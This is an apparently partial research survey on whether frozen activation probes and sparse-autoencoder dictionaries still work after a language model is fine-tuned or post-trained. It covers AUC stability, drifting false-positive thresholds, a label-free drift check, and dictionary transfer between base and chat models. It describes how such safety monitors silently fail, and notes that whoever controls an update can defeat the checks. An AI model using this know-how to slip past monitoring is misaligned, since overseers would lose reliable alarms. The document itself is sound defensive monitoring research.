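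The probes' mistakes also suggest that they respond to how dangerous a prompt sounds. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, but 29 to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. The same probes still made this mistake on the distilled models, where they flagged 38 to 68% of these benign prompts. Part of that rise may come from a shift in all the scores, so it doesn't prove that the probes relied more on alarming words.

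Tsatsos didn't test whether a probe relies on the same cues before and after an update. Comparing the two models' scores on pairs of prompts with the same words but different meanings could test this. Until someone does, a stable AUC on a dataset where word choice predicts the label is weak evidence that a probe still detects harm. According to Tsatsos, *False Sense of Security* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, that simple word counts matched their performance, and that both failed on new kinds of prompts.

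### Through the stages of post-training

After pretraining, a chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, often followed by preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning. Most of the change that affects a frozen probe seems to happen during supervised fine-tuning.

*Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission summarised by Shire and Kim, provides the most direct evidence. It tests frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and compares them with a probe refitted at each stage. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appears after the supervised stage. *The Base Case*, another anonymous submission summarised by Shire and Kim, transfers probes between checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and finds that the probes' rankings of inputs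 hold. The two results are compatible if refitted probes improve while frozen ones perform as well as before.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for telling true statements from false ones make fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 7B and 32B than on the base models, regardless of how many labels they are trained on. New probes were trained on each checkpoint, so the results don't show how a frozen probe would perform.

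*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for a different property, whether the model represents a prompt as a test. For OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and the final reasoning stage have cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. The base model's direction has a cosine with them of 0.72 (about 44°) at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 (about 34°) at 32 billion, so most of the change happens between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Tsatsos's results show that rotations near 34° can leave the AUC almost unchanged, so we can't infer from these cosines how much worse a frozen probe would rank inputs.

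Shire and Kim found the same pattern in the stages after supervised fine-tuning. The AUC changed by less than 0.001 in each of the four steps they tested, two in OLMo-2 and two in Tulu 3. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2 raised the AUC by 0.003 for a probe that averaged over the prompt's tokens, but lowered it by 0.048 for a variant that read only the last position of the formatted input.

### Truth probes after fine-tuning on invented documents

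The probes discussed so far mostly classify requests. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) froze probes that separate true statements from false ones and applied them to models with altered beliefs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic documents about an AI system with a hidden habit, such as promoting animal welfare or promoting itself. The documents also mention an invented company as if it were real. They trained a LoRA adapter either directly on the chat model or on the base model before adding it to the chat model's weights, a method they call grafting.

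Nutter and colleagues fitted the probes on the unmodified chat models, using 1,600 statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. The probes read the last token of each statement at every layer in the deepest 60% of the model where the training AUC was at least 0.95. When they trained the probes on three topics and tested them on the fourth, AUC averaged 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama. They then ran the frozen probes on the fine-tuned models, with the statements either alone or inside a conversation. The table gives AUCs for the conversation format, averaged over layers and four hidden habits.

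| Model and system prompt | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, none | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B, generic | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, none | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generic | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.950 |

Direct training lowered the AUC by 0.08 in Qwen and 0.03 to 0.04 in Llama, and grafting lowered it less in both. The AUC also depended on what the documents were about. In Qwen without a system prompt, it was 0.922 after direct training on the animal-welfare documents but 0.835 after direct training on documents about excessive optimism. Two more training seeds for the optimism documents gave 0.842 and 0.827, so the difference between the two sets of documents is probably not due to chance.

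In one variant, Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of every document so that the model could associate the content with the tag. The frozen probe then had an AUC of 0.970 on the directly trained Qwen models, close to the original 0.978. The hidden habits also weakened by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The changes that training made to the model's ordinary behaviour may therefore also have disturbed the probes.

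The third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, and its frozen probes had an AUC of 1.000 after both kinds of fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that frozen probes hold up better in larger models, because the test covered only one hidden habit, one training seed and statements outside a conversation. Probes on the unmodified Qwen and Llama models also score 1.000 on such statements, probably because the test reuses the statements that trained the probes.

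The same probes did worse on statements about whether something exists. On Qwen, the AUC for separating real entities from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training and to 0.75 after grafting. On Llama, it fell from 0.84 to 0.82 and 0.83, respectively. These drops don't necessarily mean that the probes are stale. Nutter and colleagues found that the probability of the Qwen models calling the fictional Tyrell Corporation real rose from 3% to 53% after direct training. If the model now represents the company as real, a probe that gives it a high truth score is working correctly. The general statements are a cleaner test because the invented documents had nothing to do with translations or number comparisons.

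### Why the results differ

The studies built their probes differently and tested different updates. In the table, a smaller C means the regression shrinks its weights more.

| Study | Tokens and format | Layers | C | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Last token, chat format | Six fixed layers, all counted | Not stated | Up to 595 |
| Tsatsos | Average of last eight tokens, raw text | Best layer on training prompts | 1 | 375 to 450 |
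| Shire and Kim | Average over the prompt, raw text or chat format | Best layer on held-out prompts | 0.001 or 0.003 | 3,200 |
| Nutter and colleagues | Last token, plain statements | Average over deeper layers | 0.01 | 1,600 |

How well a frozen probe holds up after an update depends partly on the property it monitors. Duan applied the same updates to four kinds of probe and found large differences between them. These differences explain part of the disagreement with Tsatsos, who used XSTest prompts, as Duan's most stable probes did. They don't explain all of it, because results also vary between studies that use the same dataset. Duan's harmfulness probes used WildGuardMix and had big drops in 36% of combinations, but Shire and Kim saw no change above 0.005 in the 11 of their combinations that used it. XSTest results vary too. Shire and Kim report that *Relative Representations Enable Portable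 White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points on XSTest after LoRA training on refusals.

The large losses come from LoRA fine-tunes made for the experiments, while Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, mainly tested public releases. But LoRA alone doesn't cause such losses. Shire and Kim also trained nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, and the median change in AUC was about −0.009, with a worst case of −0.047. They compare this with Duan's median of −0.037 and call the difference unexplained, because the model, data, task and amount of training all differ. Nutter and colleagues come closest to separating these factors. They held the model and the probe fixed and found that the choice of documents, the tag and the checkpoint used for training each changed how much AUC the probe lost.

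Choosing the best layer protects a probe to some extent. In Shire and Kim's base-model updates, AUC fell by up to 0.106 at layers other than the chosen one, though in eight of ten combinations no layer lost as much as 0.05. Tsatsos tested every layer with a simpler probe, which projects activations onto the line between the class averages, and the largest loss was 0.030. Duan's fine-tunes, by contrast, damaged probes at most of the six depths. Layer choice probably explains a small part of the conflict between these results, but nobody has tested this on Duan's models.

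**Regularisation.** A weakly regularised probe can put large weights on directions that vary little in the training prompts, so a small shift along them would change its scores a lot. Shire and Kim's results are consistent with this, since the largest fall at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157 with C at 1. Tsatsos's probes also used a C of 1 and transferred well, so weak regularisation doesn't always cause failure. Its role in Duan's results is unknown.

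**Token position.** One conjecture is that fine-tuning affects probes more at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, because the model begins to compute its reply there and fine-tuning trains it to reply differently. Averaging over many tokens would dilute this change. The last-position result from OLMo-2 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of position, because Shire and Kim also selected a new layer and a new C for the variant and changed the input from raw text to a chat format. Duan compared probes on the prompt with probes on the model's response in 12 combinations and found an average loss of 0.030 for the prompt and 0.082 for the response. Position therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether averaging over the prompt would have helped.

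The chat format alone does not make a probe fragile, since Shire and Kim's AUCs held with both raw and chat-formatted prompts. A mismatch between the format used for fitting and the one used later may do more harm. Nutter and colleagues fitted their probes on plain statements. In Qwen models trained directly on the optimism documents, the AUC fell from 0.968 on plain statements to 0.835 in a conversation without a system prompt. In the unmodified model, the same change of format lowered the AUC by only 0.022. Duan used the chat format for both fitting and testing, so a mismatch can't explain the losses in that study.

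**Size of the training set.** These studies give little evidence that frozen probes transfer better when they are trained on more prompts. Tsatsos's probes had fewer training prompts than most of Duan's but transferred better, and Duan's most stable probes had the smallest training set of the four. None of the studies varied the number of labelled prompts and measured the effect on transfer.

Duan's two models are also smaller than most of the others, and Nutter and colleagues saw smaller losses in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. But Llama and Qwen are different model families, so this comparison doesn't isolate size. To narrow down the explanations, the most useful experiment would fit last-token and averaged probes on the same prompts, with the same layer and regularisation, and run both on one set of LoRA fine-tunes.

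## Alarm thresholds that shift while ranking accuracy holds

A deployed probe raises alarms at a fixed threshold, so updating the model can change how often it raises them even when the AUC stays the same. Shire and Kim tested this on public model releases, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 cases and fell by more than half in one, although no AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

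### How the rates were compared

The 18 cases come from 16 updates between public checkpoints of at most 9 billion parameters. The first phase covered seven updates of base models, six from a base model to its chat version and one from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. All seven were tested on prompts from Aegis 2.0, and two were also tested on WildGuardMix, which makes nine cases. The second phase covered nine updates, mostly between chat models or between stages of post-training, all tested on WildGuardMix.

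For each case, Shire and Kim fitted five probes on the old model and froze them. They set the thresholds on the old model's scores for one group of benign prompts, then ran another such group through both models. A 1% threshold depends on a handful of high-scoring prompts, so they reshuffled the two groups 1,000 times and set the old model's threshold again each time.

Let FPR_old(s, d) and FPR_new(s, d) be the shares of the same test prompts that reach the threshold of probe s in shuffle d, before and after the update. The paired ratio is

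r = average over all s and d of FPR_new(s, d) / FPR_old(s, d).

A ratio of 1 means no change. If no test prompt reaches the threshold, the calculation uses a count of one to avoid division by zero. Shire and Kim call a case damaged if r is at least 2 (the probe flags too much) or at most 0.5 (it flags too little). They chose these cut-offs after seeing the first results and sorted the 18 cases after seeing all the results, so the counts describe the data but don't test a prediction.

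### Error rates before and after the updates

In the table, A stands for Aegis 2.0 and W for WildGuardMix. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts whose scores reach the frozen 1% threshold.

| Update | Prompts | r at 1% | r at 5% | Caught, before → after | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | A | 17.38 | 5.17 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
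| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | W | 9.52 | 3.48 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | A | 6.78 | 2.96 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | A | 2.40 | 1.78 | 42% → 54% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | W | 2.08 | 1.56 | 70% → 80% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | A | 2.15 | 1.83 | 41% → 54% | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | A | 1.58 | 1.23 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
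| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | A | 3.15 | 2.11 | 38% → 57% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | A | 3.22 | 1.80 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |
| **Second phase** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | W | 0.055 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, chat | W | 2.25 | 1.64 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, chat | W | 1.03 | 0.70 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | W | 1.17 | 1.18 | 73% → 74% | −0.001 |
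| OLMo-2, base to supervised | W | 5.87 | 3.70 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2, supervised to preference | W | 1.05 | 1.01 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2, preference to final | W | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Tulu 3, supervised to preference | W | 0.78 | 0.63 | 83% → 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu 3, preference to final | W | 0.91 | 0.90 | 83% → 81% | 0.000 |

At the 1% target, the frozen threshold flagged too much in eight of the nine cases in the first phase and two of the nine in the second. It flagged too little in one case. The false-positive rate rose most between Mistral's base model and its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12% on Aegis 2.0.

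Suppose that model receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Before the update, the probe raises about 10,100 false alarms and 400 correct ones, so roughly one alarm in 26 is correct. After the update, it raises about 151,000 false alarms and 790 correct ones, or one correct alarm in 192. The probe catches nearly twice as many harmful prompts, but reviewers have 14 times as many alarms to read. In all ten cases where the threshold caused too many prompts to be flagged, the probe also caught a larger share of harmful prompts.

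The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 0.738 to 0.365. A team that only counted alarms could have mistaken the drop for a decrease in harmful prompts. The update also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches, so the change in weights may not be the only cause.

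Some of the smaller rises are uncertain. In four of the ten cases, all involving Llama models, the range that covers 95% of the shuffles includes a ratio of 2. For the largest rise, the records don't fully establish that both models ran on the same type of GPU. This probably matters little, because running identical Mistral weights on two types of GPU gave ratios between 0.9995 and 1.0029. A small neural network using the same activations also had a ratio of at least 2 in seven of the nine cases in the first phase, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes.

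### Which updates move the threshold

Base-model updates account for most of the damage, but comparing the two phases can't establish that the kind of update is responsible, because the phases also differed in other ways. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave every model the raw prompt, even chat models that normally expect a chat format. In the second, chat models received their own format, and the probe averaged over the user's message only. Only the second phase chose its updates by a rule fixed in advance. In three second-phase cases, the text around the prompt also changed with the model, and two of those three are the cases where the probe flagged too much.

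The choice of token position can reverse the direction of the error. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, three thresholds flagged too little and none flagged too much. The ratio for the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 chat was 2.25 in the main test and 0.495 in the repeat. Shire and Kim also selected new layers and regularisation for the repeat, so position may not explain the whole difference.

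*The Base Case*, the anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, compares different kinds of update using the same experimental design. It freezes thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate and applies them at other stages of post-training and to fine-tunes of the final model. According to Shire and Kim, the thresholds drift, but updates to an already post-trained model move them less than updates to a base model do. This agrees with the four later post-training steps in the table, whose ratios are all between 0.78 and 1.06.

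The training data also affects how far the false-positive rate shifts. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA and measured the rate at each layer against a 1% target. After 25 steps, it missed the target by an average factor of about 1.6 with the general instructions in Alpaca and about 10 with the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. After 100 steps, these factors were lower, at 1.4 and 4.6. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but this remains a conjecture because there was only one run per corpus.

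Other updates cause probes to flag too little at their old thresholds. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied frozen probes to models fine-tuned on a few examples and tested them on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts. At some layers of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at the old threshold was 35 to 39%, close to the 33% that a probe would get by flagging nothing. If these probes still flagged at least as large a share of harmful prompts as of benign ones, they caught at most 5% of harmful prompts at 35% accuracy and at most 17% at 39%. With thresholds reset on benign prompts, accuracy was 69 to 89% across the four layers tested, so much of the ranking had survived.

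Those probes were tested on the same prompts they were trained on. With separate prompts for training and testing, and equal numbers of each class, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 50 to 85% at the old thresholds and from 60 to 85% at the new ones. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, can also reduce alarms. Shire and Kim report that *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* found fewer alarms at a fixed threshold after two of every four weights were removed.

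### The effect of the target rate

At a 5% target, five of the 18 thresholds flagged too much, compared with ten at 1%. Part of this difference is expected if benign scores are normally distributed. If they all rise by 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold set for 1% flags 2.1% of them, and one set for 5% flags 8.9%. Only the first rate is more than double its target, so the same shift counts as damage at 1% but not at 5%. The five cases that changed category all flagged between 2.1 and 3.2 times the target at 1% and between 1.5 and 1.9 times the target at 5%.

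A looser target isn't necessarily safer. Shire and Kim also tested whether each updated model missed its target by clearly more than the old model did through sampling noise. On Aegis 2.0, two of the seven updates failed this test at a 1% target, and six failed at 5%. With 1,000 prompts, the expected sampling error is about 31% of a 1% target and 14% of a 5% target, so smaller relative changes are detectable at 5%. They report that the lower noise doesn't fully explain the difference, and they have no other explanation.

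### Why AUC is the wrong test for an alarm

By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 cases has a big drop in AUC or an unusable probe. A stricter cut-off for the drop in AUC wouldn't help, because the AUC rose in six of the ten cases where the threshold flagged too much. The updates from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 both lowered the AUC by about 0.004, but the Qwen update left the false-positive rate almost unchanged, while the Mistral update cut detection in half.

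In the first phase, the rank correlation between AUC loss and the paired ratio was 0.37 across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The 95% interval, −0.17 to 0.67, is compatible with no relationship.

The AUC also gives little weight to the high scores where an alarm threshold sits, because few benign prompts score that high. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, the frozen probe's AUC on WildGuardMix fell by 0.004, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 71% to 63%, even with the threshold reset to flag 1% of benign prompts on the chat model.

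*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar pattern for probes moved between different models, a larger change than an update. On the safety dataset BeaverTails, probes trained and tested on the same model caught 82% of positive examples at a 10% false-positive rate, while probes transferred without calibration caught 55%. This gap was larger than the gap in AUC.

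The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore a better measure of ranking for an alarm, but it can't reveal a shifted threshold, because a new threshold is chosen for each model to produce the stated false-positive rate. Duan reports detection at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but not the false-positive rate produced by a threshold kept the same across models.

### The two-moment model

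The two-moment model is Shire and Kim's name for the calculation described earlier, which adjusts the old benign scores to the new mean and spread. If these scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, an old score f(x) becomes

f̃(x) = μ₁ + (f(x) − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀.

The adjustment moves and stretches the old distribution but keeps its shape, including any long tail of high-scoring benign prompts. If an update pushed one small group of benign prompts above the threshold and left the rest alone, the adjusted distribution would leave out much of the change.

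In the first phase, the modelled ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 88% of the 156 combinations. The 120 combinations in which the rate itself changed by more than a factor of 1.5 are a harder test. The model was as accurate in 86% of them, and a version that adjusted only the mean was as accurate in 27%. The 90% success rate mentioned earlier is for 63 combinations from the second phase. Shire and Kim recorded a prediction of at least 80% before scoring them.

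The change in spread may matter less for other probes. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, on probes that predict when a vision-language model will make a mistake. It found that post-training mostly shifts these probes' scores by a common amount.

### Estimating the false-positive rate without labels

Shire and Kim turned the two-moment model into a check that uses only the stored benign prompts that set the threshold T. A developer runs them through the updated model, computes the new mean and standard deviation of their scores, and treats both sets of scores as normally distributed. The estimated change in the false-positive rate is

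G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

averaged over the five probes. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, suppose benign scores have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is −0.5. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. An update then raises the mean to −3.5 and the standard deviation to 1.7. The threshold is now 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate rises to 3.9% and G is about 4. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1.5, the estimated rate would have been 2.3%.

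Shire and Kim tested the check on the 156 combinations from the first phase by comparing its warnings with the false-positive rates on separate benign prompts. In an average shuffle, about 103 of the combinations were damaged. Shire and Kim also tested several alternatives, including a rule based on Duan's two AUC criteria.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
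|---|---|---|
| AUC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated rate, G | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUC rule raised only two warnings in 156 combinations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions. It gave false warnings for nearly half the undamaged combinations, probably because many of the differences it detects lie well below the threshold.

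Counting the stored prompts that now reach the threshold worked about as well as the formula, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The formula works better when few prompts are available. With only 200, a 1% threshold depends on about two of them, while the mean and standard deviation use all 200. At that size, Shire and Kim found that G separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than the count did.

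These success rates have no confidence intervals, and the 156 combinations are far from independent because they come from only seven updates. The check's performance also varied between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it caught an average of about one of the three damaged layers per shuffle. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, it caught all 14 damaged layers but also flagged two of the three undamaged ones. On the nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral, it flagged 96% of the damaged combinations, compared with 4% for the AUC rule, and cleared 99% of the others. Shire and Kim found that someone who controls the update can defeat both the AUC rule and the estimated-rate check.

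### Which benign prompts to store

After a model update, a threshold can still work for one kind of benign prompt but fail for another. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose to 1.17 times its old value, too small a change to count as damage. On XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming, the same frozen probe raised 2.18 times as many false alarms as before. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, the share of such prompts flagged at layer 16 rose from 5% to 48%.

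Thresholds can also be wrong before any update. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) kept the models fixed and tested jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Thresholds set to give a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, gave a higher rate on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts came closer to the target rate on another, but did not match it exactly. A developer who stores only curated prompts could therefore measure the same false-positive rate before and after an update, even though the rate in use is far from the target.

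Benign prompts alone also can't show how much detection has changed, because measuring detection requires labelled harmful prompts. For Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, benign prompts would show that false alarms had almost disappeared, but not that detection had fallen from 74% to 37%.

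## How well a dictionary from one checkpoint reconstructs another

A linear probe reads one direction in the residual stream, while a dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation. A weight update can therefore make a dictionary less accurate without affecting a probe. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a base model usually reconstruct the activations of its chat version well, and *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result. Later work has confirmed this finding for several model families, but the size of the drop in reconstruction quality depends heavily on how it is measured.

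### Base and chat models

For each of three models, Kissane and colleagues trained one dictionary on the base version and one on the chat version. They trained every dictionary on middle-layer activations from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, then used it to reconstruct the other version's activations. In the table, added loss is the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and variance explained is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The figures leave out a small number of unusually large activations.

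| Model tested | Dictionary from | Active features | Loss recovered | Added loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat | Chat | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B chat | Base | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B base | Base | 95 | 98.71% | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B base | Chat | 72 | 96.82% | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | Chat | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
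| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | Base | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | Chat | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | Base | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

The base dictionary scores almost as well on loss recovered for Mistral's chat model as the dictionary trained on that model. However, it leaves 39% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat dictionary, and it uses a quarter more active features.

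Loss recovered makes transfer look better than it is because its baseline is a model with zeroed activations. On Mistral's chat model, one percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to almost 0.09 of added loss. On Mistral's base model, the chat dictionary adds more than twice as much loss as the base dictionary (0.28 against 0.12), yet its loss recovered is less than two percentage points lower.

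Cross-entropy is affected only by errors that change the model's next-token predictions, while explained variance depends on the size of every error. On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary recovers more of the cross-entropy loss than the chat dictionary but explains 17 points less of the variance. A researcher who wants to read the activations, and not just run the model on reconstructions, should look at both measures.

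### Large activations and Gemma v1

The tokens left out of the table are rare, but transferred dictionaries reconstruct them badly. In Mistral's chat model, 0.22% of activations were more than about three times the average length, and nearly all of these came from newlines and the marker that opens every text. Including them lowers the base dictionary's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% and raises its mean squared error from 1,327 to about 724,000, but doesn't affect the chat model's own dictionary. On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary's explained variance falls from 59.2% to −160%.

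Loss recovered falls only from 98.85% to 98.38% on Mistral, so it again fails to reflect most of the damage. The opening marker is the same in every text, so a monitoring tool can easily skip it, but skipping newlines could lose information. Brief further training on chat activations largely removes the problem.

The failure on Gemma v1 2B is more general, since the large activations were already excluded. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions raised its loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The explained variance was −1,499%, meaning that the squared error was about 16 times the variance. Kissane and colleagues point out that the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ unusually widely for a fine-tuned model. That makes the failure less surprising but doesn't show which part of Google's training caused it.

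A student project from the same year, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested narrower fine-tunes. It applied public dictionaries for the base models to a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code.

| Model | Cosine with base activations | Variance explained, base → fine-tune | Added loss, base → fine-tune |
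|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 0.67 | 0.97 → −10.27 | 0.51 → 4.21 |

The Gemma result is weak evidence about the effect of training on code, because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, on which base dictionaries already fail. One reader, a former Google employee, guessed that Google had distilled the Gemma models separately from different teacher models. If so, the comparison would not be an ordinary before-and-after test of fine-tuning. The students replied that the Python model was a further fine-tune of the chat model, and that the distillation explanation would also have to account for the known failure between base and chat. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how Google made the models.

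The students suggest that the similarity of the activations might predict transfer, but they had only two cases. They also tested both models on the dictionaries' original training text, not on the mathematics and code that the fine-tunes were made for.

### Old directions and harder activations

A dictionary's error can rise after an update because its directions are out of date or because the new activations are harder to reconstruct. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) separate these causes with a staleness penalty, defined as the old dictionary's error on the new activations minus the error of the best dictionary for those activations.

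They work this out for a simplified dictionary that keeps k directions and discards the rest, with no sparsity. If P_old and P_new project onto the old directions and the new best ones, and Σ is the covariance of the new activations, the penalty is

S = tr[(P_new − P_old) Σ].

This is the variance that the best directions capture minus the variance that the old ones capture.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary can keep only one direction. The best choice is the high-variance axis, which leaves a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 10%. If an update rotates the activations by an angle θ, the old direction misses an extra 8 sin² θ of the total variance of 10. A 10° rotation raises the FVU to about 12%, and a 30° rotation raises it to 30%. If both axes had the same variance, rotation would not change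 the FVU. The increase therefore depends on how unevenly the variance is spread across directions as well as on the angle.

Kissane and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation if we treat the chat dictionary as the best possible one. On Mistral's chat model, the base dictionary leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained and the chat dictionary leaves 30.8%, a difference of about eight percentage points. The base dictionary left 31.9% unexplained on its own model, so the chat activations were no harder to reconstruct than the base model's. The student project trained no new dictionaries, so its results don't allow this comparison.

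### Changes in text and changes in model

Chat models also process different text from the web pages and books on which most dictionaries are trained. Kissane and colleagues tested Mistral's chat model on its own replies to about 50 instructions. The chat dictionary explained 54.4% of the variance, down from 69.2% on the Pile, and the base dictionary explained 49.7%. Changing the text lowered the chat dictionary's score by about 15 points, and switching to the base dictionary lowered it by about five more.

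Galichin and colleagues measured the two changes separately in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained base dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset. Every dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, so a transferred dictionary couldn't compensate by activating more, as one did on Mistral.

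They then measured the FVU of each base dictionary in three settings: the base model on pretraining text, the base model on real users' conversations, and the chat model on the same conversations. On average, switching from pretraining text to conversations added about 5 percentage points of unexplained variance, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3.

Galichin and colleagues' experiment didn't include the chat model on pretraining text, so it can't show whether the loss in reconstruction from changing the model depends on the text. Kissane and colleagues' figures on the Pile suggest that the loss could be larger on pretraining text. When they moved a base dictionary to the chat model, explained variance fell by 7 points for Mistral and 15 for Qwen1.5. But they used different models and dictionaries from Galichin and colleagues, so the text may not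 be the reason.

Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models, using conversations. The base dictionaries did about 9 points worse than these. The gap might be wider with equal training, because the chat dictionaries had only 0.5 billion training tokens, a quarter as many as the base dictionaries. But part of the gap comes from the training text, since only the chat dictionaries were trained on conversations. Training a base-model dictionary on conversations would show how large that part is.

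Qwen2.5 was an exception, with hardly any loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make its base and chat versions more alike. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the label "base model" is a poor guide to how much a model differs from its chat version, and so to how hard it is to transfer a dictionary between them.

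Similar activations explain only part of these results. For 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. Galichin and colleagues compared the dictionary's error on these tokens with the distance between the two models' activations:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖², with both terms averaged over tokens.

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The old directions must therefore capture some of what changed, but perhaps not all of it. The remaining error could include new directions as well as the error that the dictionary already made on the base model. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the main effect of tuning is to change when existing features activate.

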